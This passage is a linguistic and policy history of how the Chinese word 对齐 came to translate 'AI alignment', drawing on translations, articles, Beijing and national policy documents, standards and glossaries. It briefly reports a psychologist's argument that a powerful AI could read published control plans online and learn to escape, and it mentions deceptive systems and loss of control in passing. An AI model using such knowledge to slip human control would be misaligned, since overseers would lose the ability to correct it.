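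The blogger probably used the English verb out of habit, not for lack of a Chinese one, since the same post has "human feedback" in English in one sentence and 人工反馈 (réngōng fǎnkuì, "manual feedback") in another. Using English also avoided an awkward choice between 更加一致 (gèngjiā yīzhì, "more consistent"), which is ordinary Chinese, and 更加对齐 (gèngjiā duìqí, "more lined up"), which sounds slightly odd because edges are usually either lined up or not.

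A Chinese translation of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper on a personal website uses 对齐 in full sentences. In it, models that give unhelpful answers are 没有对齐 (méiyǒu duìqí, "have not lined up") with their users, and the method is meant to 将语言模型与用户意图对齐 (jiāng yǔyán móxíng yǔ yònghù yìtú duìqí, "line language models up with user intentions").

The translator adds "not aligned" in brackets after 没有对齐, probably so that readers can compare the translation with the original. The translation also gives the English for "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful", even though "not helpful" isn't a technical term. The brackets are therefore weak evidence of how familiar 对齐 was.

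### Translations that look older than they are

Several Chinese versions of OpenAI's texts display the early 2022 dates of the English originals, so those dates are not evidence that programmers were using 对齐 for AI alignment months before ChatGPT.

*对齐语言模型以遵循指令* (Duìqí yǔyán móxíng yǐ zūnxún zhǐlìng, "Line up language models to follow instructions"), a post on a blogging site for programmers, gives OpenAI's announcement in English with a Chinese translation underneath. It has 对齐研究 (duìqí yánjiū, "lining-up research") with "alignment research" in brackets. OpenAI had written that it trained the models "with humans in the loop", meaning that people took part in the process, but in the Chinese, humans train the models 在循环中 (zài xúnhuán zhōng, "in a cycle"). This mistake is typical of translation software. The date line, 27 January 2022, is translated from OpenAI's announcement, so the Chinese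 version could have been produced at any time since then.

On the programmers' website CSDN, *LLMs之InstructGPT* (LLMs zhī InstructGPT, "InstructGPT, of the LLMs") has 4 March 2022 at the top, again the date of OpenAI's paper. It translates "Who are we aligning to?" as 我们要对齐的对象是谁？ (wǒmen yào duìqí de duìxiàng shì shéi?, "who is the object that we are to line up?"). This is less clear than the English because 对象 can mean either the thing being adjusted or the target. The translation is also less consistent than its headings suggest, because the summary under this one switches to 调整 (tiáozhěng, "adjust") for the method and for what developers do with annotators' preferences.

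Of these three translations, only *InstructGPT* contains evidence of when it was actually written. The translator's preface cites works from 2023, so at least the preface was written that year or later.

Reposts and silent edits make news articles just as hard to date. The articles are good evidence of which readers the word was reaching and how much it was explained to them, but they don't reliably show who used it first.

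### The Beijing conference of June 2023

On 10 June 2023, Stuart Russell and the Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi (姚期智, Yáo Qīzhì) held a discussion at a forum on AI safety and alignment. The forum was part of the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2018 that was among the first organisations in China to build large language models.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, covered it the same day. The English version of its report, *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), gives the subject as "AI security and alignment". The Chinese was probably 安全与对齐 (ānquán yǔ duìqí, "safety and lining-up"), since 安全 means both "safety" and "security". The English seems to be a machine translation, because it misspells the conference's name, 智源 (Zhìyuán, "source of intelligence"), as "Zhijing". Software would more likely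 have translated 一致 as "consistency" and 校准 as "calibration".

The headline gives Russell's warning that machines may try to change human behaviour, and doesn't mention alignment. The summary below it adds his worry about unrestrained competition between technology companies. Readers of financial news saw the word "alignment" as part of an event's name, in a story about more familiar dangers.

Such events probably still helped the term spread. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an English-language essay on three leading researchers, notes that they spoke mostly in Chinese, to Chinese audiences and on Chinese platforms. It argues that their views are among the most authoritative domestic ones available to people with a moderate interest in AI. One of the three is Huang Tiejun, the academy's chairman.

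The essay also describes a 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and lists "alignment and control" among the paper's proposals. This summary is in English and was written several years later, so it doesn't establish that the paper contained 对齐.

### Liu Chao's article and the word 校准

On 8 June 2023, two days before the forum, the laboratory of Liu Chao (刘超, Liú Chāo), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, posted an English text that mostly uses "calibration" instead of "alignment" (Liu 2023). The text is an English version of Liu's manuscript for Guangming Daily, a national newspaper that the Communist Party runs mainly for educated readers.

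Liu opens with "values alignment", which he says has been a subject of lively discussion since ChatGPT. The phrase occurs three times, all in the first paragraph and twice in quotation marks. He evidently didn't expect newspaper readers to know it, because he explains that researchers want to align AI's values with human ones so that AI does no harm. From the second paragraph on, the noun he uses is nearly always "calibration".

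The choice of word suits his argument. Calibrating an instrument means adjusting it to a standard, and Liu doubts that human values can be one. He has three main reasons:

- Many proposals for value alignment assume that people reason well, but economists and psychologists have found that emotion and intuition govern much of human behaviour.
- Developers try to train hatred and prejudice out of AI systems, but a system has to understand bad intentions in order to refuse bad requests. Liu's example is a request to fill a sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard.
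- People have published their plans for controlling AI on the internet, where a powerful system could read them and learn how to escape.

He concludes that people should negotiate with future AI over goals that both sides can accept, and he suggests exploring, changing and creating things as a possible shared goal. He calls this "shared values calibration", in which humans adjust their values too. The third reason makes the large assumption that a system which understands a means of control can also defeat it, but a prisoner may know how a lock works and still be unable to open it.

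The wording of the Chinese manuscript is unknown, but the English gives clues to it. Russell's *Human Compatible* appears as "AGI: A New Life", which is close to a literal translation of its Chinese title, 《AI新生》 (AI xīnshēng, "AI new life"). John Rawls's veil of ignorance appears as a "curtain of ignorance", a literal translation of 无知之幕 (wúzhī zhī mù). In a translation this literal, whether by a person or a program, "calibration" most likely comes from 校准 and "alignment" from 对齐. Liu also reports that the aim of calibration is for powerful AI to be "consistent with human values", which suggests 一致, so his manuscript may have contained all three rival words.

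The manuscript of *From “Values Calibration” to “Shared Values Calibration”* probably used both 对齐 and 校准, though this is unproven. The translation uses both "shared values" and "common values" for what must be the same Chinese phrase, so the translator may also have used "alignment" and "calibration" for a single term. But "shared" and "common" alternate in the later part of the text, while "values alignment" appears only in the first paragraph. That pattern fits a writer who introduces other people's term and then switches to his own.

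A note above the English text says that the published article differs significantly from the manuscript, so an editor could have removed either word before the article appeared in Guangming Daily. A copy of the newspaper would show what was printed, but not what Liu originally wrote.

By 2025 Liu was using the standard word. The title of Jin and Liu's journal article includes 价值观对齐 (jiàzhíguān duìqí, "values-outlook lining-up"). 校准 ("calibrate") probably survived as a verb describing the work. The English abstract of *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, which mentions OpenAI's video generator Sora and so dates from 2024 or later, says countries are exploring value alignment "to better calibrate large AI models". Sun and Wang's 2026 definition of value alignment as a "calibration method" likewise uses "alignment" as the name and "calibration"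 to describe the work.

校准 had a disadvantage as the name of the field because it means "calibration", which machine-learning researchers already used for the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its confidence is 70 per cent. But none of the writers discussed here gives this as a reason for preferring 对齐, which also had older technical meanings.

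### "Superalignment" becomes 超级对齐

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, to be led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the problem.

The Chinese name for superalignment, 超级对齐 (chāojí duìqí, "super lining-up"), translates the English part by part. 超级 already appeared in 超级智能 (chāojí zhìnéng, "super intelligence"), the Chinese title of Nick Bostrom's book, so readers who knew that term could work out that 超级对齐 meant aligning superintelligent systems. Others might take it to mean very thorough alignment, since 超级 is also an everyday word for "extremely". English readers can misunderstand "superalignment" in the same way.

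As the name of OpenAI's project, 超级对齐 can't be older than the announcement of 5 July. Whoever translated the name had little reason to look for another word, because 对齐 was already available for "alignment". The new compound would have further established 对齐 as the translation.

In December 2023, pp wrote *拨款1000万美元!剖析OpenAI超级对齐资助项目* (Bōkuǎn 1000 wàn měiyuán! Pōuxī OpenAI chāojí duìqí zīzhù xiàngmù, "Ten million dollars in grants! Dissecting OpenAI's super-lining-up funding project") for an account about deep learning and language technology. The headline uses 超级对齐 alone, the first sentence adds "Superalignment" in brackets, and the article later uses the Chinese term alone again. The description of what OpenAI would fund, including "the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems", stays in English. pp also says that the Superalignment team would get more than 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing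 power, but OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of what it had already secured.

English-language newspapers also had to explain the idea. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, a Reuters report for readers in Hong Kong and abroad, put "alignment problem" in quotation marks and described it as making AI's goals beneficial to humans. Quotation marks around 对齐 in a Chinese article from that summer would not prove that the translation was strange, because the subject was new to most newspaper readers in either language.

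The name "super alignment" later spread beyond OpenAI. Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* reports the unveiling of a joint laboratory led by the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as partners. Liu, who had mostly written about "calibration" in June 2023, became its deputy director.

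### When writers stopped explaining the word

Writers usually explain a term when they think some readers won't know it. If explanations become rarer in texts for similar readers, the term has probably become familiar. The texts from these two years are for different readers, so they are only rough evidence of how familiar duiqi had become.

On 15 September 2023 a doctoral student, Wang Qingyue (2023), gave a seminar talk called *可信LLM* (Kěxìn LLM, "Trustworthy LLM"). Although the talk was technical, Wang still explained the term 对齐. One slide includes the question 为什么要对齐？ (wèishénme yào duìqí?, "why line up?"), with "alignment" in brackets after the verb, and defines 对齐 as the process of making sure that a language model's behaviour 符合 (fúhé, "conforms to") human values and preferences.

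*使用Huggingface创建大语言模型RLHF训练流程的完整教程* (Shǐyòng Huggingface chuàngjiàn dà yǔyán móxíng RLHF xùnliàn liúchéng de wánzhěng jiàochéng, "A complete tutorial on using Huggingface to create an RLHF training process for large language models"), an industry tutorial of 6 December 2023, shows programmers how to train a model on human feedback. It uses two words for alignment and explains neither. It says that developers can use certain techniques to 确保LLM的一致性 (quèbǎo LLM de yīzhìxìng, "ensure the LLM's consistency"), so that its answers are accurate, consistent, safe and ethical. Here 一致性 almost certainly means "alignment", because consistency alone would not make an answer safe or ethical. But the same sentence also uses 一致 to describe answers that are consistent in the ordinary sense.

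A few paragraphs later, the tutorial says that the last stage of training is meant to 对齐LLM上的响应 (duìqí LLM shàng de xiǎngyìng, "line up the responses on the LLM"). A programmer who didn't know the English term could easily miss that 一致性 and 对齐 refer to the same thing. The tutorial may be a translation in which the translator or software chose a word for "alignment" separately in each sentence, as in several of the texts from before 2022.

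In 2024, the third issue of 新闻大学 (Xīnwén dàxué, "Journalism university"), a journal for media scholars, carried an article with 价值对齐 in its title. In *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Hu and Yan (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and 文心一言 (Wénxīn Yīyán, "literary heart, one word"), the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu. Using prompts that specified different values, they had the models write 720 commentaries on the ten biggest international news stories of each year from 2012 to 2023, an average of three per model on each story.

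The two models differed along national lines when they were not prompted towards particular values, and the Chinese one was closer to the values that China officially promotes. The American model was better at value alignment in what Hu and Yan call 展演模式 (zhǎnyǎn móshì, "performance mode"), which apparently means taking on the values in a prompt. In this part of the study, 价值对齐 ("value alignment") is the ability to adopt different sets of values. Most AI researchers mean something more lasting, since a system that adopts whatever values it is given would also adopt harmful ones. Media scholars had begun to use the term for their own questions, which is better evidence of its spread than the lack of an explanation.

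| Text | Date | Wording | Help for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读* | probably December 2022 | align | English only |
| Liu | June 2023 | "values alignment" in the English version | quotation marks and explanation |
| Wang Qingyue | September 2023 | 对齐 | English and definition |
| *使用Huggingface创建大语言模型RLHF训练流程的完整教程* | December 2023 | 一致性 and 对齐 | none |
| pp | December 2023 | 超级对齐 | English at first mention in the text |
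| Hu and Yan | 2024 | 价值对齐 | none in title or abstract |

The aids become rarer, but six texts are too few to establish a trend, and their types differ. An abstract has little room for definitions, and a carelessly written tutorial may omit them even if readers need them. A fairer test would be to track how one outlet, such as 机器之心, introduced 对齐 in each article from InstructGPT to GPT-4 and beyond.

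### The Tencent Research Institute

Some time after May 2024, Wang Huanchao attacked the term in *value alignment is a pseudo concept*. Wang is a senior researcher at the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat. The article begins with the departures of Sutskever and then Leike from OpenAI's superalignment team that May. According to the person who posted the English version, Wang argues that humanity is not a single subject and that alignment does not run in only one direction.

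Wang's essay attacks "value alignment" as a pseudo-concept, so the term must already have been well known among Wang's readers. AI software produced the English version, which doesn't show whether Wang wrote 价值对齐 or the longer 价值观对齐. No article by the institute from 2023 has turned up. The institute may have helped make the term popular before Wang, one of its researchers, rejected it, but the essay is evidence only of the rejection.

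## Government documents, standards and official term lists

The earliest reported use of 对齐 (duìqí, "line up level with") for AI alignment in a Chinese government document is in plans by the city of Beijing from around May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. The plans use the phrase 人类意图对齐 (rénlèi yìtú duìqí, "human-intention lining-up"). National documents in the following years mostly call for AI that people can control or that upholds values named in the documents. Two state research institutions used 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") in a November 2023 report, but no known national law or regulation contains that term.

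Official texts can call for AI alignment without using the Chinese term for it. A text uses the term only if it contains 对齐 in the AI sense. If it instead calls for AI to conform to human values, it paraphrases the idea, as the early translators did with 一致 (yīzhì, "consistent"). A demand that AI uphold 社会主义核心价值观 (shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān, "socialist core values outlook") counts as neither, because it names a particular set of values and Chinese officials make the same demand of publishers and schools.

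### "Conform to human values" in 2019

On 17 June 2019 a national expert committee issued eight principles called 《新一代人工智能治理原则——发展负责任的人工智能》 (Xīn yīdài réngōng zhìnéng zhìlǐ yuánzé: fāzhǎn fùzérèn de réngōng zhìnéng, "Governance principles for new-generation AI: develop responsible AI"). Under these principles, AI development should "conform to human values, ethics, and morality", as translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). Another English version, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences took from the newspaper China Daily, reads "conform to human values and ethical principles".

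The translators seem to have worked separately, since DigiChina has "swarm integrated intelligence" where the newspaper has "open and collective intelligence". Both chose "conform to", so the Chinese verb was probably 符合 (fúhé), an ordinary official word for meeting a rule or standard, and the passage paraphrases the idea of alignment without using the term 对齐.

In DigiChina's translation, the development of AI has to conform, rather than the AI system. A company could respect people's rights while building a system and still give it the wrong goal, which is the failure alignment researchers worry about. The eighth principle is closer to their concern. The committee wanted continued research on the risks of more advanced AI, to ensure that AI always moves in a direction that benefits society.

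The 2021 《新一代人工智能伦理规范》 (Xīn yīdài réngōng zhìnéng lúnlǐ guīfàn, "Ethical norms for new-generation AI") covers the management, development, supply and use of AI. An English summary by Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, lists six core principles: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. The list suggests that alignment was not a separate principle, though an English summary is poor evidence of the Chinese wording.

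### Beijing's phrase about human intentions

In late April 2023 the Politburo, a group of China's most senior leaders, called for the development of general AI and said officials should 重视防范风险 (zhòngshì fángfàn fēngxiǎn, "attach importance to guarding against risks"). Within weeks, the Beijing city government issued a set of measures to promote general AI and a partnership plan for the industry. Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the city also seemed keen on more work on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐).

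Heide doesn't attribute the phrase to either document. The measures are better dated than the other document. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the city issued them on 23 May 2023 under the title 《北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施》 (Běijīng shì cùjìn tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng chuàngxīn fāzhǎn de ruògān cuòshī, "Several measures of Beijing to promote the innovative development of general AI"). China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) reports that officials announced them on 30 May, at the close of a technology forum. The week's difference hardly matters here, but a chronology should state which date it uses.

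The city wanted the institutes and companies it supports to do more research on alignment, but nothing in Heide's account obliges a company to align its models. The city was stricter about models with 社会动员能力 (shèhuì dòngyuán nénglì, "social mobilisation ability"), meaning that they can influence public opinion on a large scale. Regulators would have to assess their security.

In an official list of research topics from spring 2023, 人类意图对齐 ("human-intention lining-up") most likely meant training a model to follow users' intentions, rather than a goal of government policy. OpenAI had presented its InstructGPT models as better at following users' intentions, and Chinese programmers explained the training method in the same terms. Heide discusses the phrase together with safety and oversight, which suggests a policy goal, but that grouping is his own.

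The Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) official English version of the measures somewhat supports that reading. The seventh of its 21 measures, on algorithms for large models, calls for better optimisation methods, efficient parallel training and "cognitive reasoning methodologies". A phrase about lining up with human intentions would fit more naturally in this list than among the measures on supervision, which deal with security assessments, personal data and codes of conduct.

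However, the English version contains neither the word "alignment" nor any equivalent of 社会动员能力, the other phrase Heide quotes from the passage on safety. Either the translators shortened the measures or Heide found both phrases in the partnership plan. The translation is also loose, since most of the measures describe what "the Implementation Plan" will do, although that is the name of a different document. The absence of "alignment" is therefore weak evidence about the Chinese text, and Heide's quotation remains the only evidence for the phrase.

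If he copied it correctly, it also provides a dated example of 意图对齐 (yìtú duìqí, "intention lining-up"), which is missing from the Chinese research papers. Chinese has no spaces between words, so 人类意图对齐 can be read in two ways. It can mean lining up a system with 人类意图 (rénlèi yìtú, "human intentions"), or it can be the fixed term 意图对齐 preceded by 人类 (rénlèi, "human"). Heide's "intent alignment" depends on the second reading. The first is at least as natural, and Deyi Xiong's survey of August 2023 uses the same characters in that sense.

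The city's officials used the term early compared with the newspapers. When the psychologist Liu Chao wrote for Guangming Daily about two weeks after the measures came out, he put "values alignment" in quotation marks and explained it. Officials probably got the word from researchers, though nobody has identified who drafted the passage. Heide names the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the June 2023 forum on safety and alignment, among the city's leading institutes.

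### The older sense in another Beijing plan

对齐 also appears in Beijing's documents in a sense other than AI alignment. The public draft of the city's plan for 2023 to 2025, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）* (Běijīng shì jiākuài jiànshè jùyǒu quánqiú yǐngxiǎnglì de réngōng zhìnéng chuàngxīn cèyuándì shíshī fāng'àn, "Implementation plan for Beijing to speed up building a globally influential source of AI innovation"), contains the word once, in the phrase 高维空间多模态语义对齐 (gāowéi kōngjiān duō mótài yǔyì duìqí, "lining-up of multimodal meanings in high-dimensional space").

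Here 对齐 has its older technical sense of matching data, in this case text, pictures and sound. The promised support is for developing algorithms that do this, and the clause does not concern human values. A later item in the same list, 可控内容生成 (kěkòng nèiróng shēngchéng, "controllable content generation"), is closer to AI alignment than the item containing 对齐.

In the draft's next paragraph, on 可信人工智能 (kěxìn réngōng zhìnéng, "trustworthy AI"), the city wanted research on the stability, explainability, fairness and safety of AI systems, and on protecting privacy. Alignment is not on the list, though a reader might expect it there. The government's English edition, *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023), dates the final plan 30 May 2023, so the draft must be older. Officials working for one city could thus use 对齐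 within the same few weeks both for matching pictures with words and for matching machines with people.

On 20 October 2023, five Shanghai city bodies issued *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (Shànghǎi shì tuīdòng réngōng zhìnéng dà móxíng chuàngxīn fāzhǎn ruògān cuòshī, "Several measures of Shanghai to advance the innovative development of large AI models"), which calls for research on 下一代模型架构和训练方法 (xià yídài móxíng jiàgòu hé xùnliàn fāngfǎ, "next-generation model architectures and training methods"). This phrase is broad enough to cover alignment training but does not name it.

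### Rules that name the values

On 23 May 2023, the same day Beijing issued its measures, the national internet regulator approved the first Chinese regulation specifically for generative AI, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Shēngchéngshì réngōng zhìnéng fúwù guǎnlǐ zànxíng bànfǎ, "Interim measures for managing generative AI services"). The heads of seven government bodies signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. Unlike the Beijing documents, it is binding on companies.

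Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to 坚持社会主义核心价值观 (jiānchí shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān, "uphold core socialist values"). It also lists content that the services must not generate, including incitement to overthrow the state. The regulation doesn't contain the word 对齐.

One could fairly call a company's efforts to meet this requirement value alignment, with the state choosing the values. But Article 4 covers what a service generates, while alignment in the researchers' sense concerns what a system aims at. A company could meet the requirement with a filter that blocks forbidden answers and leaves the model unchanged. The regulation comes closest to alignment training in Article 14, which requires providers who discover illegal content to correct the problem with measures such as 模型优化训练 (móxíng yōuhuà xùnliàn, "model optimisation training"). An engineer might well call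 that 对齐, but the regulators chose a phrase that covers any further training that improves the model.

The regulation also differs from alignment research in scope. Article 2 limits it to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory's unreleased model is therefore exempt, although a researcher studying deceptive systems would want to examine it before release.

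In October 2023 the Chinese government issued *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Quánqiú réngōng zhìnéng zhìlǐ chàngyì, "Global AI governance initiative"), a proposal addressed to other countries. It states that AI development should 符合 (fúhé, "conform to") the 全人类共同价值 (quán rénlèi gòngtóng jiàzhí, "common values of all humanity"), which it lists as peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. The English versions of the 2019 principles suggest the same verb, but those principles referred to human values in general instead of listing six.

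对齐 does not appear here either. The term "value alignment" describes a relation between a machine and some standard but doesn't specify the standard. The government documents do name the values, which vary with the audience. Companies serving the Chinese public had to uphold socialist values, while documents addressed to foreign governments referred to values that all of humanity supposedly shares.

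### 价值对齐 in a state research report

By November 2023 the longer term had appeared in writing close to the government. *大模型治理蓝皮报告* (Dà móxíng zhìlǐ lánpí bàogào, "Blue-cover report on large-model governance") comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its preface lists 探索价值对齐实现方式 (tànsuǒ jiàzhí duìqí shíxiàn fāngshì, "explore ways of achieving value lining-up") among the topics that had attracted attention from all sides, along with high-quality datasets, new intellectual-property rules and the security of online content.

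Here 价值对齐 is a goal of governance. The term cannot name one particular training method if people still have to find ways of achieving it. The two institutions didn't define it in the list or put it in quotation marks, so they evidently expected readers interested in AI policy to recognise it. But the sentence only records a topic of discussion and sets no requirements. The wording comes from a copy on another organisation's website, so the month on the cover is somewhat less certain than the date of a regulation in an official gazette.

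The same preface quotes Xi Jinping on the need to improve the 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (ānquánxìng, kěkàoxìng, kěkòngxìng, gōngpíngxìng, "safety, reliability, controllability, fairness") of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative lists the same four qualities in the same order. The institute's researchers could add 价值对齐 to their own list of topics, but not to a quotation from the country's leader. Such official formulas tend to pass unchanged from one document to the next, which may be one reason they were slow to include the new term.

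### Control in the frameworks of 2024 and 2025

The four qualities still appeared in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The plan opens with the aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" (translated by the China newsletter Sinocism, 2025). In August the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI to be 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng, "safe and controllable") in *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (Guówùyuàn guānyú shēnrù shíshī "réngōng zhìnéng+" xíngdòng de yìjiàn, "State Council opinions on thoroughly carrying out the 'AI+' action"). No use of 对齐 for AI alignment has been found in either document.

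Controllability and alignment overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A chatbot that gives cruel answers is badly aligned but still controllable if someone can switch it off. A system that always did what people wanted would be aligned, but it would be uncontrollable if nobody could stop it. The official vocabulary emphasizes human control over the machine more than the machine's goals.

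The AI Safety Governance Framework is the official document where one would most expect to find alignment. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version on 9 September 2024. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents it as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in an American database of AI policy, gives the date as 1 September, possibly because whoever made the entry had only the month from the cover and filled in the first day.

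Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reported that the government had drafted this version with research organisations and leading companies, so people who used 对齐 at work probably took part. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. "Loss of control" is again a term about controllability, although misaligned goals could be one cause of it.

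It is unclear whether the Chinese text of either version contains 对齐. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, Version 2.0 includes an English translation after the Chinese text. If the committee's translators rendered 对齐 as "alignment" there, that would be official evidence that the two terms are equivalents.

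The word "aligned" in the English version of an official document does not necessarily translate 对齐, because translators can also use "align with" for 符合, 一致 and other words. The headline of Jiang's (2025) China Daily article on version 2.0, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, is not evidence of the Chinese wording either. It happens to share the image of lining things up with 对齐, but "keep in line" is an English idiom for making someone behave.

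The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public product" in Xinhua's English version, which follows the Chinese word for word, and an "international public good" in Sinocism's, which uses the economists' term. Since translators can disagree about a phrase this common, we can't tell from an English version which word for alignment was in the original.

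### Standards and the rules of 2026

A technical standard could do more than a policy to settle the meaning of 对齐. Chinese standards normally have a chapter called 术语和定义 (shùyǔ hé dìngyì, "terms and definitions"), and a definition there would give companies and testers a common reference.

The national standard for evaluating large models, GB/T 45288.2—2025, took effect on 28 February 2025. The letters GB/T mark it as voluntary. The standard, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025) (Réngōng zhìnéng, dà móxíng, dì 2 bùfen: píngcè zhǐbiāo yǔ fāngfǎ, "AI, large models, part 2: evaluation indicators and methods"), divides its indicators between 理解能力 (lǐjiě nénglì, "ability to understand") and 生成能力 (shēngchéng nénglì, "ability to generate"). Its table of contents has no main category for alignment with human values, though a tester might still check for harmful answers under generation.

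The standard's chapters on terms, abbreviations and indicators all begin on its first page, so there can't be room for many definitions. Two weeks later the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued a standard for large pre-trained models. Its scope, references and terms also all start on page 1, so it can't have room for many definitions either. An association's standard would in any case show only what its members had agreed to call something.

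China's standards plans determine which individual standards it will write. The industry ministry (MIIT) and three other national bodies drew up such a plan for AI, which MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) presents in English. The plan is dated 5 June 2024 but went online only on 2 July. If a later edition gave alignment its own heading, standards on it would probably follow, and the heading would count as an official use of the term from the day of publication.

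No national plan or regulation from 2026 is known to use 对齐 for AI alignment. That year's *北京市人工智能专业职称评价办法* (Běijīng shì réngōng zhìnéng zhuānyè zhíchēng píngjià bànfǎ, "Beijing measures for assessing professional titles in AI") divides the AI engineering profession into research and development, hardware, applications, and 人工智能安全治理 (réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ, "AI safety governance").

The description of research and development lists nine fields, from machine learning to world models and agents, but not alignment. The safety branch covers testing, risk governance and ethics review. Someone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests could probably apply under either branch. The city had reportedly called for research on 人类意图对齐 three years earlier, but there is no branch called 对齐, so an engineer's certificate would have "safety governance" on it.

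CAICT, which had written about 价值对齐 in 2023, also used "safety governance" in the title of its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (Réngōng zhìnéng ānquán zhìlǐ yánjiū bàogào, "Research report on AI safety governance"). The cover has the phrase 发展负责任的人工智能 ("develop responsible AI"), which is exactly the second half of the title of the 2019 principles. Official phrases like this stay in use, so new technical terms have to be used alongside them.

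| Document | Issuing body | Date | Legal force | Wording found | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance principles | National expert committee | 17 June 2019 | advisory | "conform to human values" (English only) | paraphrase |
| Ethical norms | National expert committee | 2021 | advisory | "controllability and trustworthiness" (English only) | control |
| Beijing measures on general AI, or the partnership plan | Beijing Municipal Government | measures: 23 May 2023 | city policy | 人类意图对齐 (rénlèi yìtú duìqí, "human-intention lining-up"), quoted by Heide | term |
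| Beijing plan for 2023 to 2025, draft | Beijing Municipal Government | before 30 May 2023 | draft city policy | 多模态语义对齐 (duō mótài yǔyì duìqí, "multimodal meaning lining-up") | older sense of 对齐 |
| Interim measures for generative AI | Internet regulator and six other bodies | 10 July 2023 | binding regulation | 社会主义核心价值观 (shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān, "socialist core values outlook") | named values |
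| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | October 2023 | diplomatic proposal | 全人类共同价值 (quán rénlèi gòngtóng jiàzhí, "common values of all humanity") | named values |
| Report on large-model governance | CAICT and Chinese Academy of Sciences | November 2023 | none | 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí, "value lining-up") | term |
| Safety framework 1.0 | TC260 | 9 September 2024 | guidance | no use of 对齐 confirmed | open |
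| Global AI Governance Action Plan | Shanghai conference | 26 July 2025 | diplomatic proposal | "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" (English only) | control |
| "AI+" opinions | State Council | August 2025 | national policy | 安全可控 (ānquán kěkòng, "safe and controllable") | control |
| Safety framework 2.0 | TC260 | 15 September 2025 | guidance | "loss of control" (English analysis) | control; use of 对齐 open |
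| Rules on professional titles | Beijing city authorities | 2026 | city rules | 安全治理 (ānquán zhìlǐ, "safety governance") | another name for the work |

Both uses of the term come from texts that impose no duty on AI companies. In the one binding regulation in the table, regulators named the values instead of using the term. This is to be expected if the term came from researchers, since officials can mention a research topic in a plan as soon as scientists recommend it. But a regulation needs words that a court or an inspector can apply, and it would be hard to penalise a company for insufficient 对齐 without an agreed way to measure it.

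### Glossaries and terminology bodies

An American glossary listed the term before either of the two documents used it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translates Chinese policy and technical texts into English, and its translators record how they handle difficult terms. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* translates AI对齐 (AI duìqí, "AI lining-up") as "AI alignment". The entry was last modified on 7 July 2022.

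That is ten days before the Chinese news item with 人机价值对齐 (rénjī jiàzhí duìqí, "human-machine value lining-up") in a caption, and nearly five months before ChatGPT. It is the earliest dated evidence found of 对齐 in the AI sense, apart from the translated newsletter, whose date is uncertain. The English equivalent makes the meaning clear.

A "last modified" date is also more useful than a web page's date of posting. If Murphy keeps his column accurately, the wording of an entry can't be newer than the date beside it. It may be older, since he could have added AI对齐 months earlier and made a small correction in July. Many other entries are dated 23 March 2022, which looks like a revision of the whole list, but AI对齐 is not among them.

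The glossary translates Chinese terms into English, so Murphy had little reason to invent a Chinese term for it. He or a colleague had most likely seen AI对齐 in a Chinese text by July 2022. The entry doesn't identify that text, which might have been a government document, a research paper or a blog, so it helps date the term but doesn't show who was using it. If CSET's records still link the entry to a translation job, they could lead to an earlier Chinese use of the term than any discussed so far.

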